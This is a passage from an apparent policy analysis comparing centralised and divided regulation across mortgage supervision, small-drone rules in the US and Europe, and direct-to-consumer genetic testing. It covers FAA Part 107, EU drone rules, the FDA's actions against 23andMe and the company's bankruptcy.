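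The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift, while the FDIC insured its deposits. In 2008 the FDIC thought the bank was in worse condition than its official rating implied. The OTS resisted lowering the rating until September, a week before the bank failed. The failure was the largest in American banking history, and it would have exhausted the FDIC's insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the bank's assets. A congressional investigation blamed much of the failure on supervisors who were slow to make the bank correct its problems.

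Dividing authority did not work well here, but a single supervisor might have done worse if it had been the OTS. The FDIC saw the danger but could not get the lead agency to act in time. A second regulator is a much less useful safeguard when it can only advise the first.

In *Fixing the Fracture* (2025), a policy brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Amit Seru, who also co-wrote the rotation study, argues that divided supervision also delayed the response to Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023. But the rotation study covers Federal Reserve members with less than $10 billion in assets, and Silicon Valley Bank had about twenty times that, so the study's findings may not apply to it.

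### How much lending moved to less regulated firms

Since a 1978 Supreme Court decision about credit cards, a national bank has been able to charge customers in any state the interest rate its home state allows. Many online lenders now benefit from similar rules by having a bank in a permissive state issue their loans. Non-bank mortgage lenders take no deposits, so they avoid many of the rules for banks, although state licensing and consumer protection laws still apply to them.

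Non-banks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, tested how much of this growth came from heavier regulation of banks. They compared places that were more and less affected by four changes: tougher capital requirements, new treatment of the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of thrifts from the OTS to the OCC. Banks cut back lending where these changes affected them most, and non-banks partly filled the gap.

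The researchers used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much each cause contributed to non-banks' growth. Their 2017 working paper attributes roughly 60 percent of the growth to regulation and 30 percent to technology. Another draft from the same year gives 55 and 35 percent, so the split depends somewhat on the model, but regulation is the larger cause in both. Online lenders made up about a third of the non-bank market, according to slides by the researchers that the FDIC published. These lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience.

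These figures show that moving thrifts to a stricter supervisor sent some of the lending elsewhere. This is regulatory arbitrage in a broad sense, since much of the growth probably came from borrowers going to firms that were already outside bank regulation, without any bank changing its charter. The figures don't show that borrowers were worse off, because a non-bank lender can still offer a sound mortgage.

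### What Congress centralised

The Obama administration proposed a consumer agency for financial products in July 2009, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a year later in the Dodd-Frank Act. The bureau took over rule-making that several agencies had shared. The act also abolished the OTS, gave its thrifts to the OCC and set national standards for mortgages. According to DeBold, the mortgage standards mostly repeated protections that many states already had. Congress acted eleven years after North Carolina, and after the foreclosures had begun.

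Under the act, states kept their bank examiners and could set stricter consumer rules than the federal ones. From July 2011, national banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption from state law, and the banks' own exemption narrowed. The bureau's rule requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay took effect in January 2014 and covered nearly all home mortgages. A Federal Reserve rule had covered high-priced loans since October 2009.

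The times below are measured from September 1994, when Congress had seen enough evidence of abuse to pass the first federal act. That act is not counted as the first action because it covered so few loans.

| Measure | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Nearly 5 years (North Carolina) | About 14 years (Federal Reserve rule adopted) |
| Time to full coverage | Not reached | 15 years for high-priced loans, 19 for nearly all mortgages |
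| Time to revision | 2 months (Georgia) | About 4 years for the OCC's exemption, 10 for the 1994 thresholds |

The federal revision times depend on when the evidence became clear. The table measures the time for the OCC's exemption from 2007, when foreclosures surged, and for the thresholds from 1999, when North Carolina decided they were too high. Starting the main clock in 1980, when Congress made subprime lending possible, would add about 14 years to the first two rows. It would not change the order, but it would count the years when federal law stopped the states from using the interest caps they already had.

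## Drones: one American regulator and many European ones

Like the Federal Reserve with mortgages, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the power it needed to regulate small drones when they went on general sale. It alone governs the safety of American airspace, so a drone over Ohio has to follow the same flight rules as one over Texas. In Europe, EU law covered only civilian drones heavier than 150 kilograms until the end of 2020. For about ten years, more than two dozen national aviation authorities each made their own rules for lighter drones, which included almost every drone in the shops.

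This comparison can show whether some regulators act early and others learn from them. It does not test divided power within a country, since a French company had no second regulator to turn to if the French authority did nothing. Germany was a partial exception, because its states handled drones under 5 kilograms.

Drones also differ from mortgages and crypto because aviation law generally bans whatever regulators have not approved. Before there were drone rules, a company that wanted to photograph roofs from a drone needed individual permission, while hobbyists could often fly the same machines under little more than voluntary guidelines. Delay in writing rules hurt mainly businesses and their customers, and it encouraged illegal flying. Dutch inspectors found that about a quarter of the incidents reported in 2013 and 2014 involved professional flights without the required permit, according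 to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2015).

### France's head start

By September 2010, shops in France and the United States were selling the AR.Drone, a camera drone that people steered with an iPhone. France's aviation authority issued an interim instruction on commercial drones that year, and the government followed it with full rules in April 2012. Canada had had drone regulations since 1996 and Australia since 2002, and Britain had required permission for commercial flights by small drones since January 2010. The law firm Lexing (2014) nonetheless called France the first country to legislate on civilian drones.

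The French rules sorted drones by weight and flights by difficulty, then set out which drones could make which flights. A drone might have to stay within 100 metres of its pilot over a town, for example, but could go up to a kilometre away over empty land. Companies still needed an authorisation, but they certified their own pilots' training.

The number of commercial drone operators in France rose from zero in April 2012 to 1,495 in June 2015 (Finnegan, *Europe Introduces Unified Civil UAS Regulations to Catch Up to the U.S.*, 2021). Other counts differ widely. The space magazine ROOM (2015) reported 431 approved operators in 2014, while Charles and Purcell (*France*, 2014) reported about 1,000 in December 2014. A French official told American auditors that there were about 3,600. The counts probably cover different things, but the number clearly grew fast.

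The rules probably explain only part of the growth. Britain's rules dated from 2010, yet the number of organisations with permission to fly small drones there rose by 80 percent between January and October 2014. Drones everywhere were getting cheaper and easier to fly. Poland's authority issued five operator certificates in 2013, 316 in 2014 and more than 1,000 by mid-2015, an increase that could be due to either the rules or the improvement in drones.

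### The FAA misses its deadline

In February 2012, two months before France acted, Congress told the FAA to issue a final rule on small drones by August 14, 2014. The FAA did not propose a rule until February 2015. It then worked through more than 4,500 comments and announced the final rule in June 2016, 22 months late. The rule, known as Part 107, took effect that August. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone under 55 pounds for business, in daylight and within sight, usually no higher than 400 feet.

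Until then the FAA treated commercial flights without its approval as illegal, but its legal authority to do so was uncertain. In 2013 it tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 for flying a drone recklessly while filming a university campus in Virginia. An administrative judge dismissed the case in March 2014, finding that the FAA had no enforceable rule for such aircraft. A federal appeals board disagreed that November, and Pirker paid $1,100 to settle the case.

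GAO, Congress's auditor, compared American drone rules with those of four other countries in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). All four had well-established rules, and the FAA's proposal closely resembled them. Canada had gone further in November 2014 by letting companies fly many drones under 55 pounds without a government certificate if they met certain conditions. France and Australia had approved a few flights beyond the pilot's sight. GAO warned that by the time the FAA finished its rule, American restrictions might be well behind those elsewhere.

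| Country | Rules in place since | Commercial use that GAO reported |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1996 | More than 1,600 approvals in 2014, some for research |
| Australia | 2002 | More than 200 operators in 2015 |
| Britain | 2010 | 483 operators in February 2015 |
| France | 2012 | About 3,600 operators in 2014 |
| United States | No general rule yet | More than 500 exemptions by June 2015 |

GAO chose these four countries partly because they had made progress, so the comparison leaves out regulators that had done little or nothing. India, which GAO mentioned only in passing, banned all civilian drones in 2014 until it could write rules, which took effect in December 2018. A fair sample of independent regulators would include India as well as France.

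The FAA also had a harder job. American airspace is the busiest in the world, and drones would have to share it with more than 300,000 private and business aircraft, compared with about 20,000 in Britain and 8,400 in Australia. This could justify more caution near airports, but it is a weaker reason for delaying a rule that kept drones low, in daylight and within sight, since those limits were meant to keep them away from other aircraft.

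### What the FAA did quickly

The FAA was slow with Part 107 but moved quickly to require drone registration. Pilots reported 238 drone sightings in 2014 and more than 650 in the first seven months or so of 2015, and the FAA expected many more people to get drones for Christmas. On October 19, 2015, the government announced that owners would have to register. An advisory group of manufacturers, retailers and pilots made recommendations about a month later. The FAA published the rule on December 14, skipping the usual round of public comment, and it took effect a week later.

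The American registration rule covered nearly every drone over 250 grams, including hobbyists' drones, and almost 300,000 owners registered in the first month. Ireland began registering drones over 1 kilogram the day the American rule took effect, but the EU did not require registration in all member states until five years later.

In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for hobbyists, because Congress had barred the FAA in 2012 from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December. The same legal problem would have existed after a year of public comment, so haste did not cause the mistake.

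The FAA also worked around its own delay. The 2012 act let the government exempt some drones from the ordinary aviation rules before Part 107 was ready. The FAA granted the first exemptions to film companies in September 2014 and began using a quicker "blanket" version in March 2015. By June it had approved more commercial users than Britain or Australia, and by August it had granted over 1,000 exemptions.

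But exemptions were a poor substitute for a rule, because each company had to apply and a new model could be out of date before the answer came. The European Commission reported that by the time the FAA approved an Amazon delivery drone, the company had replaced it with a newer one. Amazon moved its tests to Canada, Britain and the Czech Republic. One American test site opened a branch in Iceland, where approval could take as little as ten days instead of more than 90.

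Drone companies were choosing a lighter regime, but this was less harmful than it could have been in crypto. A dangerous test flight in Iceland would mostly endanger people there, so Iceland had a good reason to be careful about what it approved, whereas a bad crypto licence in Malta would mostly hurt customers in other countries.

### What Europe's different rules cost

Gatewing, a small Belgian manufacturer, made a 2.5-kilogram drone for aerial inspections. Sweden imposed stricter conditions on drones over 1.5 kilograms, so the company found it hard to sell there. In France, it had to keep selling an older model to stay under a 2-kilogram limit, although the new model's extra 500 grams came from equipment that made it safer. Danish law required the drone to make a particular noise in an emergency, while Austrian law limited its noise at all times.

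The Commission used Gatewing to argue for giving the EU more power, so it is unlikely to be a typical case. But other companies faced the same underlying problem, because no country had to recognise another's authorisation and companies often had to rewrite their paperwork for each one. The Commission put the cost of an operations handbook at about €6,000 and of a safety and maintenance manual at about €12,000. A company that wrote both from scratch for each of the twelve EU countries with specific drone rules by mid-2015 would have spent more than €200,000, though most could presumably reuse some of the text.

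In the Commission's consultation, 82 percent of drone operators called individual authorisations very problematic, but only 30 percent of regulators considered them a problem. A national authority has little reason to notice what it costs companies to satisfy the other countries' authorities as well.

Finnegan reported that leading British and French drone companies expanded into the United States instead of the fragmented European market. American start-ups had received more than seven times as much venture capital as European ones since 2012, so fragmentation was not the only reason to move. By August 2020, four years after Part 107 took effect, the FAA had certified 188,395 drone pilots. Europe had about 21,000 commercial operators in May 2019. These figures are not directly comparable because a company can employ many pilots, but Finnegan concluded that the United States was pulling ahead.

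### From national rules to common ones

The EU also learned from these national experiments. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2015), a consultation paper from the EU's aviation safety agency, reported that countries which had regulated early were already simplifying their rules because detailed technical requirements had gone out of date too quickly. Most national experts also thought that flying for money rather than for fun made no difference to safety.

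France's 2012 rules dealt mainly with professional flights, while leisure drones were multiplying faster, as the French security secretariat SGDSN later noted. In late 2014, drones flew illegally over nuclear power stations and other sensitive sites. France replaced its rules on January 1, 2016. The new version took account of the experience of the industry and public authorities, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

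Switzerland, which is outside the EU but takes part in its aviation agency, had the most advanced method, a tool for calculating the risk of each proposed flight. A voluntary group of national regulators then developed a shared method for assessing risk. The EU's common rules are also based on risk. Flights in the "open" category, such as those of a light drone kept within sight and away from crowds, need no prior permission. Flights in the "specific" category usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category, for the most dangerous flights, has requirements like those for ordinary aircraft.

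Europe's experience with drone rules is better evidence for parallel experiments than the state breach laws, most of which were passed before anyone had measured whether such laws worked. But the European lessons came from regulators' impressions, not from a study comparing accidents under different rules. The Commission found no official reports on accident trends.

Turning these lessons into law took years. The Commission warned in April 2014 that the lack of common rules was a major obstacle to the market. According to *Drones*, EASA's account of the process, the agency consulted on the new approach in July 2015, published a draft in August 2016 and received more than 3,700 comments on a revised version in 2017. The EU gained the power to regulate small drones in 2018 and adopted detailed rules the next year. The pandemic delayed their start by six months, to December 31, 2020, and some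 transitional arrangements lasted until January 2024.

The EU's central process therefore took nearly seven years from the Commission's warning, while the FAA took four and a half years from Congress's order to Part 107. Without national rules, Europe's drone companies would have had no general rules for most of that time.

### Common rules, separate authorities

National authorities still decide on flights in the specific category. *Implementation of European Drone Regulations* (Janke and Uijt de Haag, 2022) gives figures collected from 23 of them between July 2021 and January 2022. Italy reported that 1,985 operators had applied for such flights. Germany reported 34, although it had more than five times as many registered operators. Finland reported five and Denmark none.

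Janke and Uijt de Haag attributed gaps like Italy's to authorities being at different stages in applying the rules and to ambiguity in what they were counting. A year after the common rules took effect, a company's chance of using them still depended heavily on where it was based.

The system could also encourage companies to shop for a lenient authority. Nawaz (2021), in *Disharmony in Harmonized EU Rules*, argued that an operator refused in one country could apply in another, and that regulators could reach different conclusions from the same risk assessment. The example was hypothetical, and Nawaz also described an Italian approval for heavy cargo flights that Germany and Austria had accepted. Janke and Uijt de Haag found a milder version of this behavior among pilots. Some Germans took online training and exams with Polish or Dutch providers, partly because of price competition, and their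 certificates were valid throughout the EU.

### American states and cities

States regulated drones even though the FAA controlled the airspace. Florida, Idaho and several others passed laws in 2013, mostly to limit police surveillance or protect privacy. The FAA declined to include privacy rules in Part 107, so state law remained the main protection against being filmed by a neighbour's drone.

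In December 2015 the FAA warned that a "patchwork quilt" of local restrictions could make the airspace less safe. It said cities and states should leave flight paths and altitudes to the FAA but could still make laws on matters such as trespass, voyeurism and police warrants.

A federal court considered that division in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017). Newton, near Boston, required drone owners to register with the city. It also banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, and flights at any height over city land without the city's permission. Since the FAA generally kept drones below 400 feet, the ordinance left almost nowhere to fly without someone's consent. Michael Singer, a local doctor with an FAA drone certificate, sued.

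The court struck down the registration requirement, the limits on flights over private and city land, and the city's own ban on flying out of sight because they conflicted with federal rules. But it did not accept that federal law had displaced every local drone law, and it left the rest of the ordinance in place. In 2023 another federal court upheld Texas restrictions on drone photography and on flying low over sites such as prisons, rejecting the argument that the FAA's powers displaced them.

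Without such a limit, a pilot crossing a metropolitan area might have to check the rules of a dozen towns. The remaining state laws fill a gap the FAA left. The states mostly protect people from cameras and the FAA protects them from collisions, so neither can provide much of the backup that overlapping regulators can offer when one of them fails.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Drone deliveries and long pipeline inspections are hardly practical if the pilot has to keep the aircraft in view. Part 107 allows flights beyond the pilot's sight only with a waiver, which the FAA grants case by case. In March 2022 an FAA advisory committee recommended a general rule for such flights, and in May 2024 Congress gave the agency four months to propose one.

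The FAA published its proposal, Part 108, on August 7, 2025, almost eleven months late. Congress had given the agency 16 months from that date to finish the rule, so the final version was due on December 7, 2026. The White House had been reviewing it since July 10 and was still doing so on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

Under the proposal, pilots of small planes that do not broadcast their position electronically would sometimes have to yield to drones. The FAA reopened comments on this disputed provision in January 2026. Adding more regulators would not resolve the conflict, because pilots and drone operators want to use the same airspace.

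The EU has had a common legal route for flights beyond the pilot's sight since the end of 2020, but it also relies largely on individual approval. The operator assesses the risk and applies to a national authority, except in a few standard situations where a declaration is enough. France, Norway and Spain had already permitted some such flights under national rules, while most of Europe had not. If the FAA finishes Part 108 in roughly its proposed form, American companies will have a general rule for routine flights that European companies still lack.

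### The three times

The clock starts in September 2010, when the AR.Drone was on sale in both markets.

| Measure | EU countries, including Britain until 2020 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | None in Britain, which already had a rule; 19 months in France | 2 years and 9 months for a fine; 5 years and 3 months for a rule |
| Time to full coverage | Just over 10 years | Nearly 6 years for commercial flights; 8 for hobbyists |
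| Time to revision | Just over a year for France's rules; 6 years and 8 months to replace the national patchwork | 4 years and 9 months since the advisory committee recommended a rule for flights beyond sight, and unfinished |

American hobbyists were covered later because the FAA could not set general flight rules for them until Congress lifted its ban in October 2018. Counting instead from January 2013, when the more capable DJI Phantom went on sale, would shorten the waits for a first rule and for full coverage by about two years and four months. France's rules would then predate the product.

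As the simple model predicts, Europe's first drone rule came before the American one and its last came after. The average wait is harder to judge, but it was probably shorter in Europe. The twelve EU countries that had adopted drone rules by mid-2015 contained about four-fifths of the EU's population, so most people in the EU lived under drone-specific rules a year before Part 107 took effect. The typical European drone company could start work sooner than its American rival, but needed new permission to work in another country.

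## Genetic tests sold to consumers: laboratories, devices, advertising and privacy

No agency has ever had sole authority over the genetic tests that Americans buy online, whereas the FAA alone decides whether a drone flight over the United States is safe. The customer mails a saliva sample to a company and receives a report on, for example, the chance of developing diabetes. Four sets of authorities each oversee part of this process.

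The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, also certifies laboratories under a 1988 law called CLIA. It checks whether staff are qualified and whether the laboratory measures samples reliably. It does not approve individual tests, according to *Sorry you asked?*, an article on gene patents. A certified laboratory can therefore read a customer's DNA correctly but give them a worthless prediction based on it.

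The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including products that diagnose or predict disease. Before a company sells such a product, the FDA can require evidence of clinical validity, meaning that the test result is associated with the disease. No other federal agency is responsible for checking this. For decades, however, the FDA chose not to check it for tests that a laboratory both designed and used.

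The FTC can sue a company that advertises a test deceptively, but it does not review tests before they go on sale. States license laboratories, and some require a doctor to order medical tests. States also make most of the privacy rules, because the federal health privacy law covers hospitals, doctors and insurers but generally not companies that sell tests directly to the public. Few states had anyone who reviewed the science behind a test.

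### Why the FDA left laboratories alone

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976. At that time, specialists in a hospital usually made laboratory tests by hand, in small numbers, for that hospital's patients. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes how the FDA left most of these tests alone while it regulated the kits that manufacturers sold to laboratories. The policy stayed in place after the conditions that had justified it changed, as central laboratories began to run complex automated tests for customers across the country.

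The FDA first suggested in 1992 that it might regulate tests that laboratories made for themselves, but it backed down when the laboratories objected. In 2000 an advisory committee to the federal health secretary recommended that the FDA review all new genetic tests, including laboratories' own. CMS considered special standards for genetic laboratories but dropped the idea in 2006. By then there were genetic tests for almost 1,000 diseases, and the FDA had reviewed about a dozen. Like the Federal Reserve with mortgages, the FDA believed it already had the power to act.

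### What the investigators bought

GAO tested the market twice by posing as a customer. For *Nutrigenetic Testing* (2006), investigators bought 14 tests from four websites that promised diet and lifestyle advice based on a customer's genes. They sent in DNA from a nine-month-old girl and a 48-year-old man, and described the two as adults of various ages and habits. They also sent in samples from a dog and a cat, but the laboratories could not process them.

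All 14 reports predicted that the customer was at risk of illnesses such as heart disease or osteoporosis, and experts told GAO that nobody could prove these predictions. The advice was based on the questionnaire instead of the DNA. When the investigators wrote on the questionnaire that the baby smoked, the company advised her to stop. One website recommended "personalized" supplements costing about $1,200 a year, which were much the same as vitamins sold in shops for $35 a year.

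The purchases exposed a weakness in each agency's work. One website used a laboratory that lacked the certificate CMS requires. Another returned two different results for the same gene in the same child. Nobody had checked the predictions or stopped the advertising.

Three of the four websites were selling one company's test, which had already failed in Britain. Three experts there had concluded that it had no value, and campaigners had urged shops to drop it. The company had stopped selling it directly to the British public by July 2002 and moved to the United States in 2003. Britain had no rule against the test, although the move looks like regulatory arbitrage. An advisory commission and bad publicity had ended the direct sales in Britain, and no American regulator ended them in the United States in the next three years.

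The FDA, the FTC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention responded to GAO's findings with warnings to consumers, which did not bind any company. The FTC settled its first case over genetically "customized" supplements seven and a half years later, in January 2014, accusing GeneLink of deceptive claims and poor data security.

Meanwhile, more reputable companies had entered the market. In autumn 2007, the Californian start-up 23andMe and the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics began selling risk estimates for a wide range of diseases, based on hundreds of thousands of points in a customer's DNA. For GAO's *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (2010), investigators bought ten tests from each of four leading companies, at $299 to $999 each. They sent every company DNA from the same five people and compared the results for 15 diseases.

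The companies contradicted each other on 9 to 12 of the 15 diseases, depending on the person. Across all five people, they did so in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. Different companies told one man that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average and above average.

That percentage somewhat overstates the disagreement, because GAO counted "average" and "above average" as contradictory even though the underlying estimates may be close. GAO also stressed that it had not done a scientific study. It emphasized the case of a donor with a pacemaker whose report gave him a reduced risk of irregular heartbeat, but one case proves little because people at low risk do sometimes fall ill.

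The contradictions arose partly because the companies chose different genetic markers from the published research. Two companies could each summarise their chosen studies honestly and still reach opposite conclusions. A customer who bought only one report had no way to know that another company might contradict it. A laboratory inspector would never find this problem either, because all four laboratories may have read the DNA correctly.

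### New York and California act first

The states acted within months of the new companies' launch. In April 2008 New York's health department sent notices to nearly two dozen testing companies, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California challenges DNA test start-ups*. On June 9 California ordered 13 companies to stop testing Californians' DNA without a licensed laboratory and a doctor's order. They had two weeks to show that they complied and faced fines of up to $3,000 a day. "We [are] no longer tolerating direct-to-consumer genetic testing in California," an official said, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *California crackdown on direct-to-consumer genetic testing industry sparks controversy*.

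By July 10 four of the companies had suspended sales in California and nine had continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA firms under microscope*. The state relented in August and licensed two of the best known, 23andMe and Navigenics. They had argued that they sold information, not medical tests, and needed no licence because outside laboratories handled the samples. MIT Technology Review's *Personal-Genomics Companies Get California License* (2008) reported that officials had reviewed their procedures and were satisfied that the companies based their interpretations on the scientific literature and that a doctor was involved.

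Neither point helped customers much. Teneille Brown noted in a Stanford Law School post that each company apparently had a single doctor reviewing orders, and reasoned that either the companies had very few customers or the review was perfunctory. The requirement to base interpretations on the literature was also weak, because four companies could all meet it and still contradict each other.

GAO's second round of purchases, made after California issued the licences, shows that licensed companies still sold unreliable predictions. GAO did not name the four companies it bought from. But according to *The lifestylisation of healthcare?*, only four were selling this kind of broad risk prediction online by 2009, and two of them were 23andMe and Navigenics, which California had licensed. California's action therefore probably got some weaker companies out of the state and confirmed that the others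 used competent laboratories, but it did not make their predictions more reliable.

*The Legal Past, Present and Future of Prenatal Genetic Testing* describes New York standards for genetic tests that go beyond the federal ones, including informed consent and a statement of each test's limitations. They apply to any laboratory that tests a sample from New York, even one outside the state. The FDA later trusted New York's reviews enough to offer state-approved tests lighter treatment under its own rule. But New York has only about 6 percent of the US population, and no other large state copied its system.

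It is hard to say how much the delay elsewhere harmed customers. Researchers at the Scripps institute in California followed about 2,000 people who had taken Navigenics' test and reported in 2011 that it had no measurable effect on their anxiety, diet or exercise over the next few months. A false result about a rare, dangerous mutation could do far more harm, but such cases would barely affect the average.

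### From letters to a warning

The FDA began talking to 23andMe in July 2009. In spring 2010 another company, Pathway Genomics, announced that it would sell its kit in Walgreens pharmacies. The FDA objected, and Walgreens held off. The FDA then sent letters telling 23andMe, Navigenics and deCODE that their tests were medical devices, according to DOTmed's *Commercial genetic tests*. That July the FDA's head of medical devices, Jeffrey Shuren, told a House hearing that the agency should have acted sooner, MM+M reported.

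The FDA then took more than three years to act against the largest seller. Its *Warning Letter* (2013) to 23andMe lists more than 14 meetings and calls, hundreds of emails and dozens of other written communications. In 2012 the company applied for clearance of a few of its test's uses but did not supply the data the agency asked for, and the FDA treated the applications as withdrawn. 23andMe had stopped communicating with the agency by May 2013 and begun advertising on television. It offered reports on more than 80 diseases in 2008 and on 254 diseases and conditions by November 2013.

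On November 22 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing the service. The agency was most worried about reports on the BRCA genes, in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false alarm might lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a false reassurance might lead her to skip screening. The FDA also feared that customers would change their own doses of drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner. 23andMe (2013) conceded that it had not met the FDA's expectations on "timeline and communication".

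In December the company stopped selling health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry reports and giving customers their raw genetic data. Customers could upload that data to a separate website that interpreted it for a few dollars, so the order did not entirely end unreviewed health predictions.

By then, 23andMe was the only substantial company left, as Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) noted. The others had been bought, had closed their consumer services or had started selling through doctors. The central regulator reached nearly the whole market with one letter, but it took six years, and much of the market had already disappeared on its own.

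### What the FDA allowed back

The FDA let the tests return in stages. In February 2015 it authorised a 23andMe test that tells healthy people whether they carry a mutation for Bloom syndrome, a rare disease that they could pass on to their children. It also decided that similar carrier tests would not need its approval in advance. In April 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. In March 2018 it added a report on three BRCA mutations, and in October 2018 it added reports on how people process some medicines.

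For the risk reports, the FDA required evidence that the laboratory detected each mutation reliably, that published research linked the mutation to the disease, and that ordinary customers understood the report. These requirements were much stricter than California's. 23andMe went from 254 health reports that nobody had reviewed to ten risk reports and a few dozen carrier reports.

The BRCA test that the FDA authorised covers three mutations, which *Germline Missense Variants in BRCA1* notes are the most common ones among people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. More than a thousand BRCA mutations are known, and most women who carry a dangerous one would get a negative result from this test. The FDA made the company explain that to customers.

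The FDA also revised its new system quickly. In June 2018, 14 months after the first risk authorisation, it decided that a company that had passed one review could sell further risk reports without another, except for the most sensitive kinds, such as reports on cancer genes. A single experienced regulator can correct its own rule quickly if it wants to. But for more than five years after 23andMe's launch, the FDA had no such system.

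### The laboratory rule and its annulment

Covington's *Unpacking FDA's Final Rule to Regulate Laboratory Developed Testing Services* (2024) records the FDA's position that its hands-off policy had never covered tests sold directly to consumers. Because the policy still applied to most other laboratory tests, including those ordered by a doctor, companies could let customers choose a test online, arrange for a doctor to sign the order, and treat the test as laboratory-developed. Color, a Californian company, began selling a test for cancer genes this way in 2015. California had required a doctor's signature to protect customers, but the signature also became a way to avoid FDA review.

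The FDA tried to close such routes. In 2014 it proposed phasing in regulation of laboratory tests over nine years, but a House committee told it to stop, and the agency shelved the plan in January 2017. Congress then considered several bills and passed none. In January 2024 CMS publicly supported the FDA and said that CMS itself lacked the expertise to judge whether tests work. The two agencies therefore agreed on which of them should judge the tests, while the six agencies responsible for the bankers' pay rule never reached a comparable agreement.

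The FDA published its final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, on May 6, 2024. The rule stated that a test is a device even when a laboratory makes it, and it would have phased out the FDA's hands-off policy over four years. The FDA estimated that the rule would affect about 79,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories, but it planned to leave many of those tests largely alone.

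A trade association for laboratories sued within the month, and a professional society for molecular pathologists followed. On March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule nationwide. The judge held that a device is a physical object and a laboratory test is a service, just as surgery is a service even though the surgeon uses instruments. Congress had put the FDA in charge of devices and CMS in charge of laboratories, and in the judge's view it had never meant their authority to overlap. The FDA had argued that the two systems complement each other, because CMS checks how well a laboratory performs a test and the FDA checks whether the test itself is sound.

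The government did not appeal, and in September the FDA removed the rule from its regulations. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that the annulment will save about $1.4 billion a year and forgo health benefits worth $3.7 billion a year. The ranges around these estimates are wide and overlap, so the rule might not have been worth its cost. The estimates also leave out any effect on the invention of new tests.

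Papagiannopoulos notes that the rule might have survived a court challenge before June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies. The FDA could have written much the same rule in the 1990s, but it waited and lost the chance. No federal agency now checks the clinical validity of most laboratory tests, and Papagiannopoulos, writing in 2026, expected that only Congress could change this. *LDTs in Flux* favors strengthening CLIA instead, arguing that laboratories already meet high standards and that device rules would cut access to tests patients need. That could work if CMS acquired the expertise it says it lacks.

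The ruling does not clearly exempt tests like 23andMe's from device regulation. The judge described a laboratory test as something that a doctor requests for a particular patient, whereas 23andMe mails customers a collection kit, which is a physical object. Nobody has yet asked a court whether such a test counts as a service rather than a product if the doctor who orders it works for the testing company and never meets the customer.

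### Fifteen million customers in a bankruptcy court

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on March 23, 2025, eight days before the Texas ruling. Its most valuable asset was the genetic data of about 15 million customers. The FDA had spent years reviewing whether the company's reports were accurate, but it had no authority over who could buy the data. A 2008 federal law bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but it does not cover life insurers or stop a company from selling the data.

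States had begun to fill this gap. Utah, Arizona and California passed privacy laws for consumer genetic testing companies in 2021, and by the time of the bankruptcy about a dozen states had such laws. The laws generally require a company to get a customer's express consent before sharing genetic data with anyone else, and to delete the data on request.

Two days before the filing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reminded Californians that they could have their data deleted, and many other attorneys general soon gave similar advice. By June about 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion. Many of them lived in states without a genetic privacy law, but the company let all its customers delete their data.

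The drug company Regeneron won the first auction in May with a bid of $256 million. On June 9, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop any sale of the data without each customer's consent. The court then approved a higher bid of $305 million from TTAM, a non-profit run by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. The judge concluded that this sale did not break the state laws. Under the deal, 23andMe put its data into a new subsidiary and sold the subsidiary, so in the judge's view the data stayed with the same business.

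The states therefore could not insist on consent, and California tried and failed to delay the sale. But TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data at any time and set up a privacy advisory board. Most of the objecting states accepted these terms, which covered customers everywhere. The attorneys general won most of these terms by bargaining, and states with no genetic privacy law took part.

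Federal protection remained limited. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote in March 2025 that any buyer of 23andMe should honour its privacy promises. But the FTC mainly punishes companies that break their promises, so customers are protected only if those promises were good. Senators introduced bills on genetic data after the bankruptcy, but Congress did not pass one that year. The FTC has also rescinded a Biden-era policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users of breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. State breach laws still apply.

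### Germany's single statute

Germany dealt with most of these questions in one law, the Genetic Diagnostics Act, which took effect on February 1, 2010. Only a doctor may carry out a medical genetic test, and only a doctor with special training may carry out one that predicts disease. The patient must consent in writing and be offered counselling before and after a predictive test. The act also restricts what employers and insurers may do with the results and sets how long doctors must keep them.

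The German law took effect little more than two years after 23andMe and deCODE began selling tests, before the FDA had sent 23andMe a letter. It covered everyone in the country at once. For German legislators the law did not come quickly, since a parliamentary commission had called for one in 2002.

A single statute still left gaps. The act covers medical and parentage tests, among others, but largely leaves out "lifestyle" tests such as the diet tests that GAO bought in 2006. It also relies on doctors to choose sound tests. European product law governed whether tests worked, and until 2022 it let most manufacturers of genetic tests certify their own products. The stricter EU law that replaced it gives manufacturers of many existing tests until the end of 2028 to comply.

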